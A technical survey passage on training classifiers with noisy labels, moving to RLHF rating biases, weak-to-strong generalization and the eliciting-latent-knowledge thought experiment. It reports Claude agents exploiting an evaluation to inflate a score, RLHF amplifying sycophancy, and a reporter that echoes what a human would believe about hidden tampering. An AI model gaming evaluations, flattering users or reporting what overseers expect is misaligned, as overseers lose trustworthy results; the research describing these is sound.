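Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss equal to $-\log$ of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Suppose annotators label 74% of a group of similar images "cat" and the rest "dog". If the network outputs a probability of $c$ for "cat", its average loss is

$$-0.74\log c-0.26\log(1-c)$$

which is lowest at $c=0.74$. The network therefore learns how often annotators record each class, just as a network trained on squared error learns the average target. The same holds for every strictly proper loss, meaning one that is lowest only at the actual label probabilities, as *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) points out.

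Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the true class is $i$, and $q_j(x)$ the probability that the recorded class is $j$. The transition matrix $T$ connects them. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the chance that annotators record class $i$ as class $j$, so

$$q_j(x)=\sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i(x)$$

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish three kinds of label noise by what these chances depend on:

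| Noise | Chance of a wrong label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The same rate $\eta$ for every example, shared equally among the wrong classes | Annotators sometimes click at random |
| Class-dependent | Depends on the true class | Annotators often label trucks as cars, but rarely cars as trucks |
| Input-dependent | Depends on the individual example | Annotators mislabel dark or blurred photos more often |

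Symmetric noise does the least harm. Suppose there are two classes and annotators flip 20% of the labels at random. An input with a true probability of 0.9 then has a recorded probability of $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The network becomes less confident, but its answer stays the same. With $K$ classes,

$$q_k=\frac{\eta}{K-1}+\left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)p_k$$

The order of the classes does not change as long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$. With ten classes, the true class would remain the most common label until annotators got 90% of the labels wrong, although a network would need a lot of data to learn it.

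Class-dependent noise can change which class the network predicts. Suppose annotators record 40% of positives as negative and make no mistakes on negatives. An input with a true probability of 0.7 of being positive then has a probability of only $0.7\times0.6=0.42$ of being labelled positive, so the network predicts "negative". More data only brings its estimate closer to 0.42.

In this case the remedy is simple. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that with two classes, class-dependent noise only shifts the point at which the network should change its answer. If annotators flip a share $\rho_+$ of positives and $\rho_-$ of negatives, a true probability of 0.5 appears as

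$$\frac{1-\rho_++\rho_-}{2}$$

which is 0.30 in the example. With 0.30 as the cut-off, the network correctly reads 0.42 as positive. Weighting mistakes on recorded positives by 0.7 and mistakes on recorded negatives by 0.3 during training has the same effect.

### Correcting the loss

Researchers who know $T$ can also correct the loss, so that the network learns the true probabilities. Natarajan and colleagues combine the losses for the two possible labels. Let $\ell(y)$ be the loss if the label is $y$, and write $-y$ for the other class. For an example with recorded label $y$, the corrected loss is

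$$\tilde\ell(y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(y)-\rho_y\,\ell(-y)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

In the example with 40% of positives mislabelled, recorded negatives keep their ordinary loss $\ell(-)$, and the loss for recorded positives becomes $(\ell(+)-0.4\,\ell(-))/0.6$. Annotators record 60% of true positives as positive, so the average loss for a true positive is

$$0.6\times\frac{\ell(+)-0.4\,\ell(-)}{0.6}+0.4\,\ell(-)=\ell(+)$$

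This is exactly the loss that the right label would have given.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend this to many classes by multiplying the list of losses by $T^{-1}$, which they call backward correction. They also describe forward correction, which applies $T$ to the network's output $\hat p$ and compares the result with the recorded label $j$:

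$$-\log\sum_i T_{ij}\,\hat p_i(x)$$

Forward correction is the counterpart of blurring a network's image before comparing it with a blurred target. In the example, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the true value, 0.7, because multiplying it by 0.6 gives 0.42, the rate in the labels.

Backward correction has the stronger theoretical guarantee, because its average equals the clean loss for every network. Forward correction is guaranteed only to have the same best network as the clean loss. But backward correction inverts $T$, which amplifies noise. If annotators mislabel 40% of the examples in each of two classes, it multiplies the recorded label's loss by 3 and subtracts twice the other label's loss. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually worked better.

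A network can still memorize wrong labels under forward correction, so *Label Noise* (2023) sets a lower bound on the training loss. For example, with 20% symmetric flips in two classes, the average cross-entropy on new noisy labels can't fall below 0.50 even if the input fully determines the true class, so a training loss below that is a sign of memorization.

### Estimating the transition matrix

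The most direct way to estimate $T$ is to have experts relabel a random sample and count how often each class became another. Patrini and colleagues also offer a method that needs no correct labels:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels without any correction.
2. For each class, find the input to which this network gives the highest probability of that class.
3. Assume that this input certainly belongs to the class, and use the network's output for it as that class's row of $T$.
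4. Train again with the corrected loss.

If the network gives the clearest example of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the estimate is that annotators label 30% of cats as dogs. The method requires a clear example of each class and a network that has learned the noisy label probabilities accurately. If the network has memorized its labels, it would output probabilities near 1, and the estimated noise would be close to zero.

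Patrini and colleagues tested forward correction on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. They changed a share of the labels in five of the CIFAR-10 classes, for instance from truck to car, and in every CIFAR-100 class. These are the accuracies in percent on correctly labelled test images, from one training run each:

| Dataset and share of labels changed | No correction | True $T$ | Estimated $T$ |
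|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

The network did almost as well on CIFAR-100 with the true $T$ as with correct labels (68.8%), even though most of its labels were wrong. It did worse with the estimated $T$ than with no correction.

Patrini and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 may have too few images per class for the estimate. But at 60% noise the method would fail even with unlimited data, because it works only if each label is more common in its own class than in any other. The noise moved labels in a circle within groups of similar classes, so 60% of beavers were labelled "dolphin" while 40% of dolphins kept that label. The images most likely to be labelled "dolphin" were therefore beavers, and the method would use one of them as its perfect example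 of a dolphin.

Forward correction helped less with real noise. Clothing1M contains a million shopping photos in 14 classes, with labels derived from the sellers' text. Patrini and colleagues estimated $T$ from 50,000 images that also had correct labels. Forward correction raised the accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, but training on the 50,000 correct labels alone gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million noisy labels with forward correction and then fine-tuning on the correct ones. They didn't fine-tune the uncorrected network, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed, but most of the gain probably came from combining the two sets of labels.

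### Losses that tolerate noise

Some losses need no estimate of $T$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a loss $L$ tolerates symmetric noise if its values for all possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the network outputs:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(f(x),k)=C$$

The proof takes one line. Let $R$ be the average loss with correct labels. A share $1-\eta$ of the labels is right, and the rest are spread evenly over the wrong classes, whose losses add up to $C$ minus the loss for the right class. The average loss with noisy labels is

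$$(1-\eta)R+\frac{\eta}{K-1}(C-R)=\frac{\eta C}{K-1}+\left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)R$$

Below the same noise limit as before, the factor in front of $R$ is positive, so the network with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss.

Mean absolute error meets the condition. For a classifier it is proportional to $1-\hat p_y$, where $\hat p_y$ is the probability given to the recorded class, and summing this over all $K$ possible classes always gives $K-1$. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition because its sum depends on the network's output. With three classes, the sum is 4.8 for the output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) but 3.3 for a uniform output, so training on random labels makes the network less certain.

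The guarantee is weaker for other noise. For class-dependent noise, Ghosh and colleagues also require the right label to be more common than any single wrong one, and the clean loss to reach zero, which requires the input to determine the class. The example with a true probability of 0.7 doesn't meet this last condition. Absolute error is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most common recorded label, so here it would give "negative" a probability of 1, and its outputs couldn't be used as estimates of the true probabilities.

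Training with absolute error is also slow. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's score for the recorded class has size $1-\hat p_y$ with cross-entropy but $\hat p_y(1-\hat p_y)$ with absolute error. An untrained network with 100 classes starts at about $\hat p_y=0.01$, where the gradient is a hundred times smaller with absolute error than with cross-entropy. The smaller gradient limits how much the network learns from wrong labels, but also how much it learns from correct labels that it doesn't predict yet.

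Newer losses try to keep the tolerance and train faster. Generalized cross-entropy, $(1-\hat p_y^{\,r})/r$, changes gradually from cross-entropy to absolute error as $r$ goes from 0 to 1. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, propose α-MAE, which combines absolute error with a loss that is linear in the network's raw scores $z$:

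$$-z_y+\frac1K\sum_k z_k$$

This adds up to zero over all labels, so the combination still meets the condition, and its pull doesn't fade when $\hat p_y$ is small. They report these accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Loss | Correct labels | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 58.7 |
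| CIFAR-10 | α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute error | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 42.0 |

α-MAE is much better than cross-entropy under symmetric noise, but has little or no advantage with 40% class-dependent noise. There the learning-rate schedule mattered more than the loss. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant until near the end of training instead of lowering it gradually, α-MAE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, while cross-entropy's rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%. Anyone comparing losses should therefore tune the schedule for each one.

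### Results on human labels

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photos with labels from ordinary annotators, so researchers can train on real mistakes and test on correct labels. Hu and Ma compared more than a dozen losses on them in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026). With the least accurate set of CIFAR-10N labels, cross-entropy reached 61.8% test accuracy, generalized cross-entropy 75.3% and the best of their own losses 82.0%. On CIFAR-100N, cross-entropy reached 49.7% and a strong recent loss 59.4%. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested α-MAE on the same two tasks, where it reached 81.3% and 59.4%.

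In Hu and Ma's tests, networks trained with cross-entropy on correct labels reached 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on CIFAR-100. The best losses therefore recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to human labeling errors on CIFAR-10 and about 45% on CIFAR-100. Changing the loss function helps substantially, but real label noise still reduces accuracy as of 2026.

Hu and Ma also tested artificial label noise that depended on the input, for which the losses have few guarantees. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels affected, their best loss reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for cross-entropy. Networks trained with older noise-tolerant losses often improved quickly, then lost accuracy as they fitted the wrong labels. The theorems describe the best possible network for unlimited data, so they don't rule out memorization.

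### Selecting examples by their loss

Researchers can also try to find the wrong labels instead of changing the loss. Networks usually fit correct labels before they memorize wrong ones, so a high loss early in training suggests that the label is wrong. If a network gives a photo a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the loss is 0.1 if the recorded label is "cat" and 3.0 if it is "dog".

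A network that picks its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) describes how co-teaching reduces this risk by training two networks at once. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest losses and passes them to the other network to train on. The two networks start from different weights and make partly different errors, so each can filter out some of the other's mistakes.

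Co-teaching discards the images it rejects, although only their labels are suspect, whereas DivideMix still trains on them. On each pass through the data, DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for labels that are probably correct and one for labels that are probably wrong. Images in the low-loss group keep their labels. The others are treated as unlabelled, and the networks' own predictions become their targets. DivideMix also uses two networks, so that errors don't build up in one. In 2020, Cordeiro and Carneiro ranked combined methods of this kind ahead of tolerant losses used alone. The accuracies above compare losses only with one another, so they don't show whether the newer losses now match the combined methods.

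Selecting by loss can discard difficult examples with correct labels, because their losses are also high. The network then never learns these unusual cases. Selection can also keep wrong labels when they are plausible. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) found that if an image is so degraded that the wrong label fits it, networks learn that label as easily as a correct one. The losses for correct and wrong labels then merge, and the selection fails.

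### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, looks for wrong labels after training and allows for the fact that a network may be more confident about some classes than others. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a network trained on the rest, so that no network has seen the labels it is checking.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
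3. If an example's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the example as probably belonging to it. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Tabulate the recorded classes against the probable ones. The table estimates how often each class became another.
5. Remove or recheck the examples whose two classes differ, then train again.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "lynx". An image labelled "cat" with a predicted probability of 0.65 for "lynx" is suspect, but an image labelled "lynx" with a probability of 0.7 for "cat" is not, because the network usually gives cats a higher probability than that.

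The best way to find wrong labels may be to use networks that trained on the examples being checked, rather than networks that never saw them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared detection methods on images and tables with artificial and real noise. In most cases, the best approach averaged the predictions that networks made for each of their own training examples, then ranked the examples by how far the recorded class was ahead of the strongest other class. The comparison had each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, a number that users rarely know.

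Replacing suspect labels can improve a network even when the new labels come from a model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. A model relabelled the training data, and its labels differed from the original human ones in 21% of cases. A system trained on the new labels scored higher on a test that kept its original human labels. The improvement can't come from imitating the relabelling model, because no model was used to make that test.

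### What noisy labels cannot reveal

All these methods rely on assumptions about the noise, because noisy labels alone determine only the recorded probabilities $q(x)$. If 42% of the labels for some type of input are positive, the true probability could be 0.7 with 40% of positives mislabelled, or 0.42 with no mistakes. When $T$ can differ for every input, each value of $q(x)$ has many such explanations, and data from other inputs cannot rule them out. The same problem arises with biased reconstructions, where an archive contains only the sum of truth and bias.

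If $T$ is the same for all inputs, the labels contain more information about it, but still not enough to determine it. In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014) tried to learn $T$ as an extra layer on top of the network. They point out that infinitely many combinations of network and layer fit the labels equally well, including one where the network learns all the noise and the layer leaves its output unchanged. To avoid this, they added a penalty that pushes the layer to learn the noise instead.

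If some inputs are certainly positive and others certainly negative, the recorded labels determine the error rates and the true class probabilities uniquely. With two classes, $q=\rho_-+(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p$, where $p$ is the probability that an input is truly positive, $q$ is the probability that it is labelled positive, and $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the fractions of positives and negatives that are mislabelled. The highest value of $q$ is then $1-\rho_+$ and the lowest is $\rho_-$. If $q$ ranges from 0 to 0.6, for example, annotators missed 40% of positives, and an input with $q=0.42$ has $p=0.7$. This also requires assuming that $\rho_++\rho_-$ is below 1, because otherwise swapping the two classes would explain the labels equally well.

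The estimate is wrong if no example is certain to be positive. Suppose the clearest positive has a true probability of 0.9. The highest $q$ is then 0.54, so the estimated share of positives that annotators missed is 46%, and the method converts a $q$ of 0.42 to 0.78 instead of 0.7.

For input-dependent noise, Ghosh and colleagues prove that tolerant losses still find the right classifier if each example's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong classes, no example's error rate reaches $(K-1)/K$, and the clean loss can reach zero. If the lowest possible clean loss is $r$ instead, the clean loss after training on noisy labels is at most

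$$\frac{r}{1-K\eta_{\max}/(K-1)}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest error rate of any example. With ten classes and error rates of up to 45%, the loss at most doubles. But real mistakes are rarely spread evenly, since people who mislabel a wolf usually call it a dog.

Without such assumptions, researchers need more information, such as correct labels for a random sample that covers every type of input. Several independent labels per example also help, as a third dataset does in triple collocation, unless all the annotators make the same mistake because the picture is misleading.

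### Wrong labels in test sets

Test labels contain mistakes too. If a share $\epsilon$ of them is wrong, a classifier's measured accuracy is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,a+\epsilon\,m$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on the correctly labelled examples and $m$ is how often it gives the recorded wrong answer on the rest. If $m$ is the same for all classifiers, the ranking depends only on $a$ and stays correct. But suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, classifier A has $a=90\%$ and never gives a recorded wrong answer, and classifier B has $a=85\%$ and does so 30% of the time. A scores 72% and B scores 74%.

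*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the 50,000 validation labels in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, are wrong according to one human relabelling and 15.7% according to another. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 main classifiers got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong by the first relabelling. This group therefore contained about 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

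This is a problem for benchmarks that keep only the examples current models fail on. In the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the images had no correct label. ImageNet-A also keeps images that a model failed on, but only about 10% of its labels were wrong, perhaps because people then selected the clear images from among them.

Correcting ImageNet-Hard changed the rankings only slightly. When Guo accepted only classes that people had found in the image, the best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model's accuracy changed little because a quarter of the answers counted as errors were correct, while 13% of those counted as correct had matched wrong labels.

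Corrections had a larger effect on a test of language models that write database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public answers. In one example, the reference query had swapped longitude and latitude. They then corrected a random sample of 100 examples from the larger BIRD development set and retested 16 systems. Some moved by up to nine places in the ranking, and CHESS rose from seventh place to first as its score increased from 62% to 81%.

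The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, where 1 means the same order. With 100 examples, each answer counts for one percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily change places. The corrections also made some unclear questions easier to understand. Still, one system's gain of 19 points is too large to dismiss, and the original ranking was clearly a poor guide.

Simulations of random errors can miss the effect of systematic ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test that uses a language model as judge, flipped the judge's labels at random in 1,000 simulations. The rankings barely changed, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which could favour some models over others.

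Badly written questions can also affect rankings. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random did.

Errors also spread when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that benchmarks derived from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, contained mistakes inherited from the originals. Sometimes one wrong answer had been copied into many variants of a question. Two benchmarks with a common source can therefore produce the same ranking of models because they share wrong answers.

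## Learning from people and weaker models whose labels are systematically wrong

Developers of language models often train on judgments because nobody has a list of correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. RLHF therefore uses a person's judgment as its reference method.

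People sometimes pick the worse answer by accident, and these mistakes average out. But people also tend to prefer answers that are long, confident or flattering. A reward model can detect these qualities in the text, so it learns to reward them.

### Preference labels that favour length and flattery

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's own views. People also tended to choose longer answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model told to prefer longer answers reproduced about 57% of the human choices in two large collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, so not all of this preference is bias.

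RLHF can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the model's behaviour. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose two answers are equally good and people pick the longer one 57% of the time. The reward model then learns a score difference of $\ln(0.57/0.43)=0.28$. RLHF typically also penalizes the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, with strength $\beta$. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. If the two answers started out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives the longer one 94% of the time.

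The size of the effect also depends on the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the original model already gives. To prevent this, the paper proposes choosing, from the models no more sycophantic than the original, the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested whether models trained on preferences rely on such features more than people do. It isolated one feature at a time and compared the model's choices with those of human judges. Across features, the model disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper links this to differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the training data, which a reward model can use as a shortcut. A majority vote on matched answers can therefore reveal an error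 that the original labels helped to cause.

Written instructions to the judge may not prevent the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers using a constitution, a set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices that computes a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours. The weight for sycophancy was positive, so the model rewarded it. They then required undesirable behaviours to have weights of zero or below, and penalizing sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions. This correction works because it adds information about which behaviours are undesirable, which the labels lack.

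Removing one bias can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length made the reward depend less on length. The corrections also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted a longer answer. According to the paper, a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence, so it makes sense to measure those as well.

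### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

People may eventually have to judge work that they cannot fully understand, such as a million lines of complicated code. To study this problem with existing systems, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a small language model. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
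2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

where the ceiling is the result of step 3. In one test on ImageNet photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, would score 0, as the research group EleutherAI points out. That is also what unlimited training data should produce, because the student would learn the average label for each input. Any gain has to come from limited training and from what the student learned before it received the labels.

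The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. With ordinary fine-tuning, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, converted to two-class questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
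| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The students did worst on the task that matters most for RLHF.

Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor disagrees. A simple loss of this kind is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{supervisor's label})+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{student's current answer})$$

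where CE is the cross-entropy. Suppose the supervisor's label is "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Ordinary training pulls that probability towards 0. With $\alpha=0.6$, the combined loss pulls it towards 0.6, so the student can keep its answer. The drawback is that the student's own mistakes get the same protection, so the method depends on the student often being right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

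With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Using a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next, improved results on chess but not on predicting preferences. For preferences, the PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first trained on the text of the answers without any preference labels. Generalized cross-entropy, one of the noise-tolerant losses for wrong class labels, did not improve results.

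### How much students copied their supervisors' mistakes

A student can beat its supervisor and still copy most of its mistakes. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $a$ the share of its correct labels that the student agrees with, and $c$ the share of its mistakes that the student copies. With two classes, a student that rejects a wrong label is right, so

$$\text{agreement}=wa+(1-w)c,\qquad \text{accuracy}=wa+(1-w)(1-c)$$

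With $w=0.7$, $a=0.9$ and $c=0.6$, the student agrees with its supervisor 81% of the time and is right 75% of the time. It is five percentage points more accurate than the supervisor, even though it copies 60% of the supervisor's mistakes.

After ordinary fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students copied some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the cases where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formulas means that the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

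Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This surprised Burns and colleagues, who suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit when fine-tuning data are limited.

Students also picked up mistakes as training went on. In the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. No examples had been repeated yet for it to memorize, so it was probably learning the kind of mistake its supervisor makes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point according to correct labels gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping according to held-out labels from the supervisor, which contain the same kinds of mistake.

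The students' internal features were better than their answers. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's features reached 72% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 78% when the model had first been fine-tuned on the supervisor's flawed labels, and a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels reached 82%. Someone with a few correct labels might therefore do well to fine-tune on the flawed labels first and save the correct ones for a small final step, such as training a linear classifier.

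### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

Burns and colleagues tested whether the type of error matters by building supervisors with the same accuracy but different errors. They trained linear classifiers on the features that a language model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors.

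The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels. The researchers also tried adding random flips to the labels of an imitable supervisor. The students roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy without the added noise, so they had learned its systematic errors but not the random ones.

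The researchers saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned language models on labels that contained errors. The students learned the errors quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's answer and then asked what the student thought, so the student could match every label by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This result is a warning about future models, which may be very good at predicting what people will say. The students in this study had never been trained to predict small models, so imitating their supervisors may have been unusually hard for them.

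### What later experiments and theory added

Students gain more when their supervisors make different mistakes from their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks. The more similar the supervisor's and student's mistakes were before training, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy, and it weakened to −0.35 after allowing for them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also identifies how similar the two models' internal features are as a key influence on the gain.

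Goel and colleagues also challenged the idea that a student can at best reach the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Same model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

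The student was right on 71.9% of the examples that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right. It was right on 42.2% of the examples that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it may be chance, since a second model trained on correct labels would not make exactly the same mistakes as the first.

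They also compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, a model's approval of another model's work will become weaker evidence that the work is right.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which mistakes a student inherits when it is linear and trains on squared error. In the simplest case, one can split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part that it cannot, $e_\perp$. If $A$ is the squared error that the student would have with perfect labels, then

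$$\text{supervisor's error}=\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2+\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2$$

The student beats its supervisor when $\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$. Emulators can beat their solvers for a similar reason.

Unlabelled data cannot always show whether this condition holds. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the same inputs and supervisor's labels are consistent with two possible truths. Training a student on those labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 under one truth and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 under the other. Some correct labels can settle whether the condition holds, and the number needed depends on how much the existing data leave undetermined rather than on the size of the student's representation. The theory does not cover the ordinary fine-tuning of language models, which is nonlinear.

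*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about brief fine-tuning on weak labels. In its framework, this method does not converge to the right function even with more data, because the original model and the labels are both biased. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate which weak labels are correct, so that training can rely on those.

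A student's earlier training also affects how well it learns from noisy rewards in reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models which failed to generalize often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. Fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning before reinforcement learning restored generalization.

The highest reported PGR is 0.97, which a team of Claude agents reached in an automated research experiment after 800 hours of combined work. Two researchers at Anthropic had earlier spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23, using a small Qwen model as the student and an even smaller one as the supervisor. But The Decoder reports that the agents' gains vanished in production, and Anthropic's technical account describes agents exploiting the evaluation in ways the researchers had not anticipated.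 PGR is calculated from correct labels, so repeated scoring gave the agents information that a real weak supervisor would not have. The result is good evidence that agents can optimize a measurable score, but much weaker evidence that they found a general solution.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

Even perfect training labels may not make a model truthful on questions that the labellers cannot answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center.

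An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. To do this well, it has to model what will happen in the room, including any tampering with the camera. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch the videos and label the right answers.

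Training could produce a reporter that is either a direct translator, which turns the predictor's information about the room into an answer, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say.

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty stand | No | No | No |
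| Theft hidden by a fake image | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

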